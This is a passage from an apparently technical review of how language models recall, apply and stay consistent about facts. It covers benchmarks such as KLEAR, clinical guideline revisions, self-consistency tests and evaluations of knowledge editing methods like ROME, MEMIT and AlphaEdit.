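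The size of the gap is hard to take at face value because the models did worse than chance. Random guessing among the three possible labels would score 0.33. The models averaged 0.226 when they reasoned step by step and 0.196 when they didn't, both a little lower than the headline figure. On the group of items that includes the metformin case, the average was about 0.04. Scores this low suggest that the models were consistently choosing a label that the answer key counts as wrong.

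One published example shows how this can happen. The premise reports that 40% of wounds had healed two weeks after treatment with a cream, and the statement is that the cream speeds up healing. One model chose neutral, explaining that the claim couldn't be inferred because the study had no control group. Jullien and colleagues describe this answer as correct, but their template for such items gives the label as contradiction, so a model that reasoned well would get no credit. Neutral also fits their own definition better, since the cream may or may not have worked.

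The instructions differ too. In the knowledge check, the model is instructed to use "established medical knowledge", but in the task it only has to judge how the statement relates to the premise, so it could reasonably leave out medical facts that the premise doesn't mention. The check also tests more than knowledge of a fact, because it spells out how the fact applies to this patient and the model has to judge that explanation. Comparing the check with the task therefore means comparing the ability to recognize a finished argument with the ability to construct one.

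Some of the failures are clearly failures, however the task is interpreted. In one item, a woman has fever, flank pain, painful urination and a positive urine culture, but her physician blames a pulled muscle. Asked whether she has a urinary tract infection, one model wrote that the evidence supported it, then chose "contradiction" because the physician disagreed. In the same study, models nearly always accepted a direct statement that the culture and symptoms confirmed an infection. The study had only 40 items, ten in each of four groups, so it is better evidence that such failures occur than of how common they are.

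### Supplying the knowledge and then the application step

If a model fails a task even when it is given the fact it needs, the failure can't be due to not knowing that fact. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) uses this idea in a benchmark of 287 multiple-choice questions in Korean, and also varies how much work it takes to apply the same knowledge.

Kim and colleagues began with 7,340 questions from existing Korean tests and found that 61.1% needed recall alone. Among the questions that needed some application, accuracy fell from 88.5% on the easiest to 60.0% on the hardest. But the hardest questions also required specialist knowledge about twice as often, so the drop could have come from the harder application or from the specialist knowledge. To separate the two, they had GPT-5.5 list the facts and rules behind an existing question and then write harder questions that used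 nothing else. When they only told the model to keep the knowledge the same, 20.4% of its draft questions needed outside knowledge, compared with 1.9% when it had the list.

One set of questions is about recovering traces of fuel from fire debris. The original question describes charcoal hanging in the space above the debris in a container and asks for the name of the method, which is adsorption. There are two harder versions:

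- In the one-rule version, the charcoal becomes "small black carbonaceous granules" in a metal mesh. The solver has to infer that the granules capture the vapor.
- In the competing-rules version, further details point to other methods. A hot water bath suggests steam distillation, a vial of solvent suggests solvent extraction, and the space above the debris suggests the headspace method. The solver has to decide which rule governs the case.

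Each model answered every question three times: without help, with three relevant facts in the prompt, and with those facts plus statements about how they apply. GPT-5.4 wrote the added text from the list of knowledge, without access to the questions. The table shows accuracy on the 209 competing-rules questions, in percent.

| Model | No help | Facts supplied | Facts and application supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
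| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.3 | 94.3 | 97.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.8 | 89.5 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 68.9 | 80.9 | 87.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.3 | 81.3 | 87.6 |
| K-EXAONE | 45.5 | 75.6 | 87.1 |
| A.X K1 | 37.3 | 64.6 | 79.9 |
| Solar Open | 28.2 | 62.7 | 77.0 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 23.4 | 36.8 | 50.7 |

On the 78 one-rule questions, the facts alone raised the scores of every model except Aya Expanse to between 83.3% and 100%. More errors remained on the competing-rules questions, where adding statements about how to apply the facts raised every model's score by a further 2.9 to 15.3 points. In the fire debris case, A.X K1 chose the headspace method without help and solvent extraction with the facts. It chose adsorption only when the prompt also included an explanation that the method depends on how the fuel is captured, not on where.

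These results partly answer the objection about a second skill. The models that did well on one-rule questions once they had the facts could clearly read the Korean, follow the case and handle the format, so their errors without the facts had to do with the knowledge. The errors that remained on competing-rules questions even with the facts are the best evidence here of failed application. They were common in weaker models and rare in the strongest. GPT-6.1 Sol missed 12 of the 209 questions when it had the facts.

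Two difficulties remain. The first is deciding where knowledge stops and application starts. A chemist might say that knowing what adsorption is includes knowing that the method depends on how the fuel is captured. A model that improves after reading this rule may have lacked knowledge that the testers had classified as application.

GPT-5.4 read the reasoning behind the wrong answers that K-EXAONE, A.X K1 and Solar Open gave without help, and classified 73.4% of those on competing-rules questions as application failures. Yet supplying the facts alone removed nearly half of these models' errors. Reminding a model of a fact may also help the model apply it, or the labels may be unreliable. In either case, the change in accuracy after adding the facts is better evidence than a judgment based on the model's reasoning.

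The evidence that competing rules make a question harder is also weaker than it first appears, because most of the one-rule and competing-rules questions come from different original questions. Only 30 originals led to both kinds, and on those the difference was statistically significant for just one model, A.X K1, which scored 51.7% with one rule and 21.7% with competing rules. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% on both. The absolute scores come from a deliberately difficult set. Kim and colleagues started mainly from questions that Korean models had missed and kept only new questions that GPT-5 nano answered incorrectly. OpenAI models wrote and checked the questions, so the set may favor GPT-6.1 Sol.

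### Combining the two designs

A model that scores well once it is given the facts may have lacked them before, or may have had them and failed to recall them. Mancoridis and colleagues checked whether models had the relevant knowledge but didn't supply it. Kim and colleagues supplied it without checking for it separately. Both steps are needed to find out whether a stored fact goes unused, so each fact should be tested in three ways: with a recall question, with the task when the fact is not in the prompt, and with the task when it is.

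For example, the tester could ask who designed the Velmar Lighthouse, an invented building, and then ask whether its designer also designed a certain bridge. Finally, the tester would repeat the bridge question after telling the model that Edda Marsh designed the lighthouse. The table shows how to interpret the results when the model gets the bridge question wrong without being told the designer's name.

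| Recalls the fact? | Passes the task with the fact supplied? | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model has the fact but doesn't use it |
| Yes | No | The task needs another fact or skill |
| No | Yes | The fact is missing, or the model can't recall it |
| No | No | The task needs something else, and the fact may be missing too |

The first row is the one that matters for application, but testers should interpret it carefully because putting a fact in the prompt also signals that the fact is relevant. A model that passes only with the fact supplied may be able to use it but fail to retrieve it without that cue. For someone deciding whether to rely on the model, the practical result is the same as if the model couldn't use the fact, since real questions rarely come with the relevant fact attached. The remedy might differ between the two cases.

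### Using a revised medical guideline

The October 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues is the closest of these to knowledge editing because it tests what a model does with knowledge that has changed. They collected 1,709 revisions to recommendations in clinical guidelines. In the main experiment, they prompted each of 14 models with the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and asked it to write the updated recommendation.

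GPT-5 then judged each response on several criteria. A response recognized the revision if it reflected the general direction of the change. It fully incorporated the revision only if it included every clinically important component, such as the eligible patients, the dose and the strength of the recommendation. If a new guideline extends a drug to older patients at a lower dose, a response that extends the drug to them but leaves out the dose would recognize the revision without fully incorporating it.

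The researchers examined one small model, Qwen3-4B, most closely. It recognized the revision in 90.8% of its responses and fully incorporated it in 58.5%, a gap of 32.3 points. Across the 14 models, the gap ranged from 20.1 to 37.4 points. Larger models did better on both measures, but moving to a larger model in the same family didn't significantly narrow the gap.

This gap comes from a stricter standard rather than a harder task, because both scores come from the same response. A response that includes every component of a revision will also reflect its direction, so full incorporation could hardly have exceeded recognition. Models also have more chances to miss a component when a revision has more of them, which is consistent with longer recommendations being much less likely to be fully incorporated. The prompt also asked for a direct and concise recommendation, which may have encouraged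 the models to leave things out.

Clinical correctness is a more useful measure of the harm than completeness. Qwen3-4B's responses were clinically correct 80.2% of the time, and those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, 91.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap is 20.1 points when measured by completeness and 6.4 when measured by correctness. Two physicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's responses and found 144 incomplete, 61 of which they also judged clinically wrong. The overall gap based on their judgments was 40.3 points, larger than the gap based on GPT-5's judgments of the same responses, though the sample was deliberately weighted toward certain kinds of revisions.

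Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's responses kept advice from the old guideline. Instructing the model to prioritize the new evidence lowered this to 4.3%, but the share of responses that fully incorporated the evidence rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. When the new information is in the prompt, the usual problem is therefore an incomplete answer rather than an outdated one. This may not hold for a fact edited into the weights, because the model then has no text to consult.

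### Reasoning correctly and acting otherwise

A model can also fail by working out what to do and then doing something else. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied this failure with bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among buttons with different average rewards. The player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) does this by scoring each button by its average reward plus a bonus for having been tried less often.

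The researchers told Gemma 2 27B to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. In 87% of its responses, the button with the highest calculated score was the right one. But after a correct calculation, the model chose that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it picked the best of the buttons it had already tried.

This is often called a knowing-doing gap, but it differs from a failure to use a stored fact, because the model has just written the answer in its own response and doesn't need to retrieve it from its weights. The model also seems generally able to act on information about rewards, since it came close to the algorithm's performance when Schmied and colleagues had it try every button once at the start. Its main weakness was that it explored too little. A test of factual application would miss this, and a poor score on a bandit problem is weak evidence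 of whether a model will use the location of the Eiffel Tower when it plans a trip.

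## Checking a model's answers against one another

All the tests described so far need an answer key. A tester without one can still compare a model's answers with each other. If one answer gives Edda Marsh as the designer of the Velmar Lighthouse (an invented example) and a later one gives someone else, the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing who the designer was. In self-consistency testing, the tester looks for such disagreements. The decoding method called self-consistency is a different technique, which samples many answers to one question and takes a majority vote.

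### Three kinds of consistency

- **Across paraphrases.** The model should give the same name when asked who designed the lighthouse and when asked who its architect was.
- **Between producing and judging.** A model that answers "Edda Marsh" should say yes when asked separately whether Marsh designed the lighthouse.
- **Between a fact and what follows from it.** A model that says Marsh designed the lighthouse and that Marsh came from Norway should also say that the lighthouse's designer came from Norway.

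Paraphrases test whether recall is stable, and judging compares recall with recognition. Only questions about what follows from a fact test application.

### Asking in other words

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested BERT and similar early models, which fill in a blank in a sentence. They collected 328 sentence patterns, such as "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on", for 38 relations. They scored each model by the share of pairs of patterns that produced the same answer. They left out relations with several right answers, because a model can name both Albania and Bulgaria as neighbors of Greece without contradicting itself.

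BERT-large gave matching answers for 61.1% of pairs of patterns. It got 48.1% of facts right with a standard pattern, but only 29.5% right with every pattern. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate. Agreement was still some evidence of knowledge, since BERT-large's consistency was 65.2% on facts it got right with at least one pattern and 48.1% on the rest.

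More recent models' answers also depend on wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrases checked for changes in meaning, with random sampling turned off so that any variation came from the wording. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 was correct on 52.3% of questions in the original wording and on 52.7% when each question was scored by its most common result across wordings. The grade changed for 16.5% of questions, but overall accuracy barely changed because gains on some questions canceled losses on others. Such canceling may explain why Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in WikiProfile.

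The study compares grades rather than answers, so it needs an answer key. The grades for factual questions are correct, incorrect and not attempted. Two different wrong answers therefore count as consistent, while a wrong answer and a refusal count as inconsistent. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-3.5's grade changed for 21.8% of questions. It was correct on 9.1% in the original wording and 6.8% by majority, so the grade must have changed between incorrect and not attempted for at least 5.9% of questions.

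Faghih and colleagues treat a correct answer to at least one wording as a sign that the model has the fact but doesn't retrieve it reliably. This is reasonable for names and dates that are hard to guess, but every extra wording gives the model another chance to guess correctly. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right each time would get at least one of eight wordings right 57% of the time, if its guesses were independent.

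### Asking the model to judge its own answer

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce generator-validator consistency. In the simple version of this measure, a model is consistent if it approves the answer it has just produced. Li and colleagues noted that this version is flawed because a model that approves everything gets a perfect score.

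An example shows how misleading the simple version can be. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and judges any answer correctly 90% of the time. It approves its own answer when the answer is right and it judges correctly, or when the answer is wrong and it judges incorrectly:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The table compares this model with three others that also answer 70% of questions correctly.

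| How the model judges its own answers | Approves its correct answers | Approves its wrong answers | Agrees with itself | Approved answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 66% | 95% |
| Always correctly | 100% | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| Leniently toward its own mistakes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 72% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The two models with the highest agreement are the worst at judging answers. The lenient model shows the problem more likely to occur in practice, because whatever led it to a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer. High agreement therefore does not prove knowledge. The last column is more useful, but calculating it requires an answer key.

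Davidson and colleagues use the term self-consistency differently, to mean how often a model's verdict on its own answer is right. On their measure, the first model in the table scores 90% and the model that approves everything scores 70%. Each model gets 70% right without checking, so the judging adds 20 points for the first model and nothing for the other. This measure also requires an answer key.

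Li and colleagues fixed the simple version in two ways. For some tasks, they randomly asked the model for either a correct or an incorrect answer, and counted it as consistent only if it later judged that answer to be the kind they had requested. For others, they had the model choose between two options in random order, such as a correct and a misleading answer it had written to a trivia question. A model that approves every answer or always picks the first option now scores about 50%. GPT-4 averaged 75.8%, with 95.3% on trivia and 62.0% on an arithmetic puzzle. Neither fix detects a mistaken belief. Bruce Willis's real first name is Walter, but a model that has learned "John" would give John as the correct answer and then choose it.

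Some researchers compare the probability a model gives an answer with its confidence when judging it. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, found that "fruit" was Gemma 2 2B's most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of", although the model said no when asked whether olives are fruit. That is a real contradiction. But a low probability doesn't always conflict with a yes. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both answer the same question, and a model should approve both even though it will usually produce the more common phrase. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this with the score

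s(y) = log P(y when asked for a correct answer) − log P(y when asked for an incorrect answer)

A rare phrase is unlikely whether the model is asked for a correct or an incorrect answer, so its rarity largely cancels out. The corrected score should be high for answers the model treats as correct and low for those it treats as incorrect. The correction works only if the model follows the unusual request for an incorrect answer.

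### Incoherence and the automated lower bound

Mancoridis and colleagues ran a similar test on the 32 concepts from their explain-and-use benchmark. They asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then separately asked each model whether each of its items was an example. Because a model that always said yes would contradict itself on half the items, the incoherence score is twice the rate of disagreement, the same correction for chance as in their classification task. The overall score was 0.22, or disagreement on about 11% of items, and the models' scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

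The researchers conclude that models hold conflicting versions of a concept, not just a consistently mistaken one. A simpler explanation for some of the cases is that a model may understand a concept well enough to recognize a bad example but have difficulty constructing a good one, as with the payoff tables in game theory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04 in game theory and 0.44 in each of the other two subjects.

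Their second procedure needs no new human labels and can start from any benchmark. The researchers used MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered a question correctly, they had it write five more questions about the same concept and answer them. The model also wrote a version of each answer with a subtle error, then graded both versions. A grade counted as a mismatch if the model rejected its original answer or approved the altered one. The mismatch rate was 0.62 after doubling in the same way, so about 31% of the grades were mismatches.

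Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on Potemkin understanding because it misses any mistake the model approves, while a mismatch on an original answer means that either the answer or the grade was wrong. The argument is weaker for the altered answers, because if the model's change left the answer correct, the model was right to approve it and failed only at writing an error. Because the score is doubled, 0.62 is also easy to misread as the share of questions a model misunderstands.

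The models rank very differently on the two procedures, so a good score on one consistency test is a poor predictor of the score on another. o3-mini had the lowest incoherence score, 0.03, but scored 0.66 on the lower bound. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best lower-bound score, 0.36, but scored 0.61 on incoherence.

### Consistency and clinical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The study has 3,951 test instances, covers 491 concepts and uses 12 tests:

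- In two tests, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that a different option is correct, then answers the new question.
- In four tests, it writes an answer with a specified kind of reasoning, such as a correct answer with a flawed explanation, then judges whether the text fits that description.
- In six tests, it writes examples, non-examples or properties of a concept, then judges them.

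To put the tests on one scale, Mancoridis and Hitzig convert each agreement rate p to (p − p₀)/(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the rate expected by chance, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models averaged 0.89 when judging their own valid examples, but −0.08 when judging whether reasoning they had deliberately left incomplete was incomplete. When the researchers repeated 200 instances five times each, 92.3% of the results matched the most common result for that instance, so random variation explains little of the disagreement.

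A bias toward saying yes could explain some of the agreement. In all ten tests that end with the model judging its own text, the consistent answer is "yes", even when the question is whether a non-example is invalid. A model that always said yes would score a perfect 1 on these tests, even after the correction for chance. Li and colleagues had found the same flaw in the simple version. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to endorse.

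Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated clinical errors that physicians had confirmed. In one such error, a model discussed anxiety with a heart patient who reported chest tightness, and didn't put urgent safety instructions first. Among models with similar scores on medical exam questions, the more consistent ones repeated more of the errors. An increase of 0.1 in consistency went with about 12% higher odds of repeating an error. They call this the consistency dilemma, because developers want consistent models for systems that check their own work.

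The evidence for the dilemma is thin. The analysis has 440 combinations of model and concept, but only about nine models, since there are 49 concepts. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict errors on that concept. The overall association also depends heavily on the incomplete-reasoning test. Without it, the estimated effect fell by 45% and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for similarities within each model. That test rewards a model for noticing gaps in its own reasoning, so it is odd that higher scores went with more clinical errors, many of which were omissions. A tendency to say yes might explain both the higher scores and the errors, if the same models also accept a patient's account too readily, but the study did not test this.

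The study also excludes questions that need only recall of a single fact, such as which tribe Crazy Horse led. Its results are a good reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone, but they don't show how consistency relates to errors about single facts.

### A fact and what follows from it

The simplest consequence of a statement is that its negation is false. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) adds that a model that answers "unknown" to a statement should also answer "unknown" to its negation. Models can break even these rules when asked about the statement and its negation separately.

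*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) proposes a graded measure of whether a statement g follows from a statement f in a model's view:

E = 1 − P(f is true and g is false)

The landmark example from the previous section, where the conditional failure rate was 0.30, shows a weakness of this measure. If we treat shares of landmarks as probabilities, E is 1 − 24/100, or 0.76, because the 20 landmarks that the model could not place count as successes. A model that could place only ten of the 100 landmarks would score at least 0.90, however badly it planned.

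Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, looked at related facts more broadly. They started with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading material to the prompt, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. Repeating the same answer is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep to it under pressure. To predict which facts would hold up, they also asked about an average of about eight neighboring facts and calculated

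S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p is the share of correct answers to the main question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m neighbors. If a model always answers the main question correctly and scores 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 on four neighbors, S is about 0.75.

Answers were more stable on facts with high S. When other agents pushed a wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the top 35% of facts and by 28.8 points on the bottom 35%. But S counts correct answers about the neighbors, so it needs an answer key and partly measures how much the model knows about the subject. Some neighbors are only loosely related to the main fact, so a model can get them wrong without contradicting itself.

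### Inconsistency and failures of application

A failure to apply a fact creates a contradiction only if the model has all the facts it needs. Suppose a model answers that Marsh designed the lighthouse and that Marsh came from Norway, but also answers that the lighthouse's designer came from Denmark. These answers can't all be true, so the tester can detect the failure without an answer key. If the model has no information about where Marsh came from, "Denmark" doesn't contradict its other answers. Paraphrase and self-judging tests would miss the failure in both cases, because the model could name Marsh as the designer however the question is phrased and rate that answer correct.

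An inconsistency doesn't always mean that application has failed, either. A model that names Marsh when the question is worded one way and someone else when it is worded another way may have the fact but recall it unreliably. If the model names the wrong designer and then rejects its own answer, it may recognize the fact without being able to recall it. The tester would still have to check that the model accepts Marsh, since it might reject every name.

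A model can also give contradictory verdicts when it has useful information about a fact. Davidson and colleagues imagine two people, one of them right, who disagree about the score of a 2013 basketball game. From GPT 5.4's rates of accepting true and false scores, they calculate that it would accept only the right score 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4%, both 10% and neither 17.6%. Anyone can see that accepting both is a contradiction, but rejecting both looks consistent unless the tester knows that one of the scores is right.

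A model can also be consistently wrong. If it has learned the wrong designer for the lighthouse, it may give that name however the question is worded, approve it as an answer and reason correctly from it. Its recognition, recall and application then agree, but its answers are false. Knowledge editing can aim for this result, as when an edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Consistency is therefore part of a successful edit, but it doesn't show that what a model learned in training is true. Asking an edited model to approve its own answer is still a weak test of the edit, because a model that accepts both the old and the new answer will approve whichever one it gives.

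## Testing whether an edited fact reaches related questions

Suppose an edit changes a model's answer about the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. Researchers first judged editing methods by asking which city the tower is in, rewording that question, and asking about other landmarks. An edited model can answer all of these correctly and still recommend traveling to France when asked how to visit the tower.

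### The standard scores

Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, set out the three usual scores while introducing an editing method of their own:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the original prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".
- Generalization is the same share for paraphrases of that prompt.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about other subjects for which the model keeps its old answer. The Louvre, for example, should still be in Paris.

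There are two ways to decide whether an answer counts. The more lenient way compares two probabilities, so the tower edit succeeds if

P(Rome | prompt) > P(Paris | prompt)

An edit can be tested by comparing the probabilities of the old and new answers or, more strictly, by checking what the model writes. The choice matters most for specificity, which measures whether facts about other subjects stay the same. The lenient test of specificity requires only that the old answer be more probable than the new one. If an edit changes one subject's location from Paris to Rome, a model that then places the Louvre in Milan still passes as long as it gives Paris a higher probability than Rome. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3, the old answer was still more probable than the new one for 72.7% of the prompts about other subjects, but the model wrote the old answer for only 31.0%.

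All three scores measure recall. None requires the model to infer that the tower is now in Italy, or that the street signs near it are in Italian. They also don't detect damage to other facts about the tower, such as its height, because the specificity prompts are about different subjects. None is a multiple-choice test that offers both the old answer and the new one.

### Six criteria for ripple effects

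*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces the RippleEdits benchmark to cover what the standard scores leave out. The benchmark takes triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and uses hand-written rules and templates for 54 relations to generate questions about each edit. It has 2,000 edits based on recent real facts, 1,000 on random facts and 1,000 on facts about popular subjects. The paper gives the total as 5,000, but these sets add up to 4,000. The random and popular edits are false because they replace the true object with another of the same type.

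One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows what each criterion requires afterward.

| Criterion | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Name Prince as a sibling of Carminowe, because the relation holds in both directions |
| Compositionality I | Include Carminowe's profession among the professions of Prince's siblings |
| Compositionality II | Name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
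| Subject aliasing | Name Carminowe as a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Still name Tyka Nelson, Prince's real sister, as a sibling |
| Relation specificity | Still name the same woman as Prince's mother |

The two compositionality criteria differ in where the edited fact comes in the chain. A question about the language spoken in the Eiffel Tower's city uses the edited location first, then a fact about Rome. A question about which city the restaurant Le Jules Verne is in doesn't mention the tower, and uses the fact that the restaurant is in the tower before it uses the edited location.

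Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had taken effect and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. This excludes many failures caused by missing facts, as the conditional failure rate does for native facts.

Editing the weights with ROME, MEMIT or MEND (which trains a second network to compute the weight change) gave average scores between 38% and 66%. Even these averages overstate how well the methods worked. For example, MEMIT with GPT-2 averaged 49.6% on popular subjects, but that includes scores of 100% on subject aliasing and preservation. It averaged about 24% on the other four criteria, including 6.7% on logical generalization.

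The researchers got better results with a much simpler method. They left the weights alone and began the prompt with a sentence such as "Imagine that the Eiffel Tower were in Rome." On random facts, this raised the average score of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to 82.5%, compared with 48.7% for ROME. It also did less damage. On popular subjects, LLaMA scored 78.0% on relation specificity with the prompt and 20.6% with ROME. Each method was scored only on its own successful edits, so the questions weren't exactly the same, but that could hardly explain differences this large. A more serious reservation is that putting the fact in the prompt suggests to the model that it is relevant, as also happens when testers supply native facts.

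Edited models repeated the old answer in a minority of their failures. In samples of 200 failures from each of three models edited with ROME, between 20.5% and 27% of the answers were the original ones. The rest were either responses like "unknown" or answers that were wrong both before and after the edit. The medical models described earlier, which had revised guidelines in their prompts, also rarely repeated the old advice.

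Models recall native facts about popular subjects more reliably than facts about obscure ones, but after an edit, they had more trouble with the logical consequences when the subject was popular. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because a popular subject has more related facts that need to change.

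### What a multi-hop score should be compared with

The benchmark *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on questions that need two, three or four facts, or hops. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the model should also give a new answer when asked who is married to the prime minister. One part of the benchmark uses real changes like this one, and the other uses invented changes, sometimes several in the same chain of facts. In one example, the creator of the film *WALL-E* becomes James Watt, whose employer is the University of Glasgow, and the university's headquarters move to Beijing. When asked which city the creator's employer is headquartered in, the model should then answer Beijing instead of Emeryville.

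A low score on such questions doesn't prove that the model failed to apply the edit. Suppose that a model gives the edited fact correctly 95% of the time and the unedited fact 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will have both facts for

0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76

of the questions. A score of 76% on the combined questions is therefore what a model with perfect application would get. Only a lower score suggests a failure of application. If the model scores 60%, it has failed on 16 of every 76 questions for which it had both facts, or about 21%.

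The errors may not be independent, since a model that knows one fact about a subject often knows others. This hardly matters with rates of 95% and 80%, because the model must know both facts for between 75% and 80% of the questions, but with two rates of 60% the share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Zhong and colleagues took the safer approach of counting the questions for which the model recalls every fact. Lucky answers can also hide a failure, as with the question about the currency at the Eiffel Tower.

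Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-J only on chains in which the unedited model could recall every fact. Before editing, it correctly answered only 40.5% of the multi-hop questions about the original facts, even though they gave it three wordings of each question and accepted a correct answer to any of them. After MEMIT made the invented changes, the model recalled every fact in 91.3% of the chains but correctly answered 7.0% of the questions.

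So the comparison for an edited fact should include how well the model applies native facts. A reasonable prediction is

predicted score = R × A

where R is the share of chains in which the edited model recalls every fact, and A is the share of questions that the unedited model answers when it has every fact. The table makes this calculation for GPT-J when its prompt encouraged it to reason step by step. A is then 39.5% for the invented changes and 46.8% for the real ones.

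| Changes | Method | Every fact recalled (%) | Predicted score (%) | Actual score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | MEND | 60.4 | 23.9 | 11.7 |
| Invented | ROME | 84.6 | 33.4 | 19.9 |
| Invented | MEMIT | 91.3 | 36.1 | 11.8 |
| Real | MEND | 98.5 | 46.1 | 38.2 |
| Real | ROME | 97.7 | 45.7 | 11.3 |
| Real | MEMIT | 98.9 | 46.3 | 4.8 |

GPT-J applied its native facts less than half the time, so much of the gap between recall and multi-hop accuracy existed before editing. Editing made it worse in all six cases, though only by about 8 points when MEND made the real changes. Those changes all concern who holds a position, such as head of state, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that MEND may be particularly good at editing such relations.

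The prediction may still set a slightly unfair standard for the edits. An unedited model may have seen the combined answer in its training text, since an article about the prime minister's wife is likely to describe her that way. It can then answer the two-hop question by recalling a single fact. After an edit, the new combined answer may never have appeared in the training text, in which case the model has to put the facts together. Some of the shortfall might therefore arise because only native facts can be recalled in combined form.

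GPT-J dates from 2021, so these scores are not a guide to current models. The method is still useful, and a tester can apply it to any model by asking it the same questions before and after an edit.

### Too little change and too much

A June 2026 paper by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measures both kinds of ripple failure. For each RippleEdits edit, the researchers assembled one set of facts that should change and another that should stay the same. They then calculated two rates:

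positive ripple rate = facts that changed to the right new answer / facts that should change

negative ripple rate = facts that were right before the edit and wrong after it / facts that should stay the same

A perfect edit would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. The table shows the results for GPT-J when each method edited only the target fact. PMET is another locate-then-edit method, and GLAME uses a graph of related facts to help an edit spread.

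| Method | Positive ripple rate (%) | Negative ripple rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| MEMIT | 58.2 | 65.9 |
| PMET | 58.9 | 66.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| GLAME | 68.2 | 54.5 |
| Average | 62.5 | 64.7 |

On average, the edits changed about 63% of the facts that should have changed and about 65% of those that should have stayed the same (the negative rate). AlphaEdit had the highest negative rate even though it is designed to protect other facts. The negative rate may understate the damage, because its denominator includes facts the model already had wrong, which can never count as disturbed.

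These results are for one old model, and Huang and colleagues had to decide which facts belonged in each set. They audited a sample of the sets and judged 92.5% fully valid, so mistakes in the sets probably account for little of the failure. Both rates also varied with how closely related the facts were inside the model, which is relevant to the cause of the failures.

### Recent AlphaEdit and MEMIT scores

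Park and colleagues tested AlphaEdit and MEMIT on 100 RippleEdits edits about popular subjects, making one edit at a time. The table compares their results with the 2023 results for MEMIT on GPT-2, also for popular subjects. All figures are percentages.

| Criterion | MEMIT, 2023 | MEMIT, 2025 | AlphaEdit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 6.7 | 18.8 | 21.0 |
| Compositionality I | 45.2 | 25.6 | 48.2 |
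| Compositionality II | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Subject aliasing | 100 | 13.1 | 100 |
| Preservation | 100 | 7.4 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 24.3 | 22.0 | 59.7 |

Both methods scored zero on Compositionality II, where the question doesn't name the edited subject, and so did Park and colleagues' own method. How strong this evidence is depends on how many questions the researchers scored. If a method's true success rate were 21.2%, as MEMIT's was in 2023, it would get ten questions in a row wrong about 9% of the time and twenty in a row less than 1% of the time. RippleEdits has an average of 3.9 such questions for each popular subject, so 100 edits should supply about 390. But the benchmark's rules drop every question that the model couldn't answer before the edit, and Park and colleagues don't report how many remained.

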